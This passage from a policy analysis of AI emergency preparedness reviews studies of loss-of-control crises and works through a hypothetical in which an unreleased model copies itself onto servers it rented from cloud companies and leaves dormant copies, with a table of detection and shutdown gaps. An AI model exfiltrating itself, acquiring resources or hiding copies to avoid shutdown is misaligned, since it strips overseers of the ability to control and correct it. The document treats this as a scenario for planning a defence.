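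These numbers only illustrate the method, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and the people who built the scenarios also did the rating. The paper lists 28 scenarios in the library in one place and 29 in another. The finding that one gap can ruin a response depends on how strictly raters judged whether a capability could be replaced, and in a real emergency people often find a clumsy substitute. The method also doesn't determine when to act, so a government would still need triggers like the ones a developer sets for itself.

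Still, the paper identifies a gap in British planning, and this finding doesn't depend on the paper's ratings. The national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Britain's risk register also treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. No department is clearly responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis.

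RAND, an American research organisation, studied loss of control in more depth in 2025, in several papers that Gruetzemacher summarises. Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency framework that emphasised readiness and coordination among many parties, and Boudreaux and colleagues outlined the institutions a government would need in order to respond. Vermeer examined last resorts, including shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Mengesha and colleagues object that work of this kind covers one type of crisis and ignores the rest. But an agency with one year and a small staff would probably get more from a detailed plan for one emergency than from a table that covers many types of crisis but is four-fifths empty.

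Gruetzemacher adds that preparation affects whether leaders are willing to act. A president will hesitate to cut off a region's power if hospitals and food supplies would fail within days. Backup supplies would make the order less damaging and so easier to give. A hostile system could also leave dormant copies on other machines, which responders would have to find before restoring anything.

### An escaped model on rented servers

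Mengesha and colleagues suggest a scenario that tests these arrangements well, in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto servers it has rented from a cloud company. Suppose this happens in the United States in December 2026, and nobody has yet been hurt.

| Question | Likely answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it? | The developer, from a large outgoing transfer or missing records | OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the July attack |
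| Who else might notice? | The cloud company | It sees a customer who pays the bill |
| Who tells the government? | The developer, under the voluntary practices | No federal law clearly requires it |
| Who decides what to do? | The developer for its own machines, and the cloud company for the rented ones | No agency has clear charge of the whole response |
| Who can force a shutdown? | Perhaps a court, or an agency adapting an existing power | Officials would have to find the right power during the emergency |

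The cloud company could probably end the rental within minutes, for fraud or a breach of its terms, once someone persuaded it that the customer was an AI model. The most urgent task would be finding out which company to call. If the model had rented servers from five companies in three countries, the developer would need to find and persuade all five, and a copy could keep running at any company it missed.

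The Kill Switch Act would help less than its name implies. This case closely fits one of the Act's examples of loss of control, a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But the developer might not be a covered entity, because the model is unreleased, and if the escape began during a test, the exclusion could apply as well. Even if the Act applied, the Secretary could give orders only to the covered entity involved in the incident, normally the developer, which can't switch off servers belonging to someone else. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also deals with the developer's own work. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but the copy would already be on the rented machines.

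Legislators could close this gap by giving one named official the power to order any company hosting an escaped model to preserve a copy of the evidence and shut the model down, subject to quick court review. Cloud companies would reasonably worry that a mistaken order might shut down the wrong customer's business. Requiring the company to isolate the servers from the internet first, and to delete nothing, would limit that damage. Even before a law passes, a developer, a cloud company and a federal agency could rehearse the scenario and check that they know how to contact one another.
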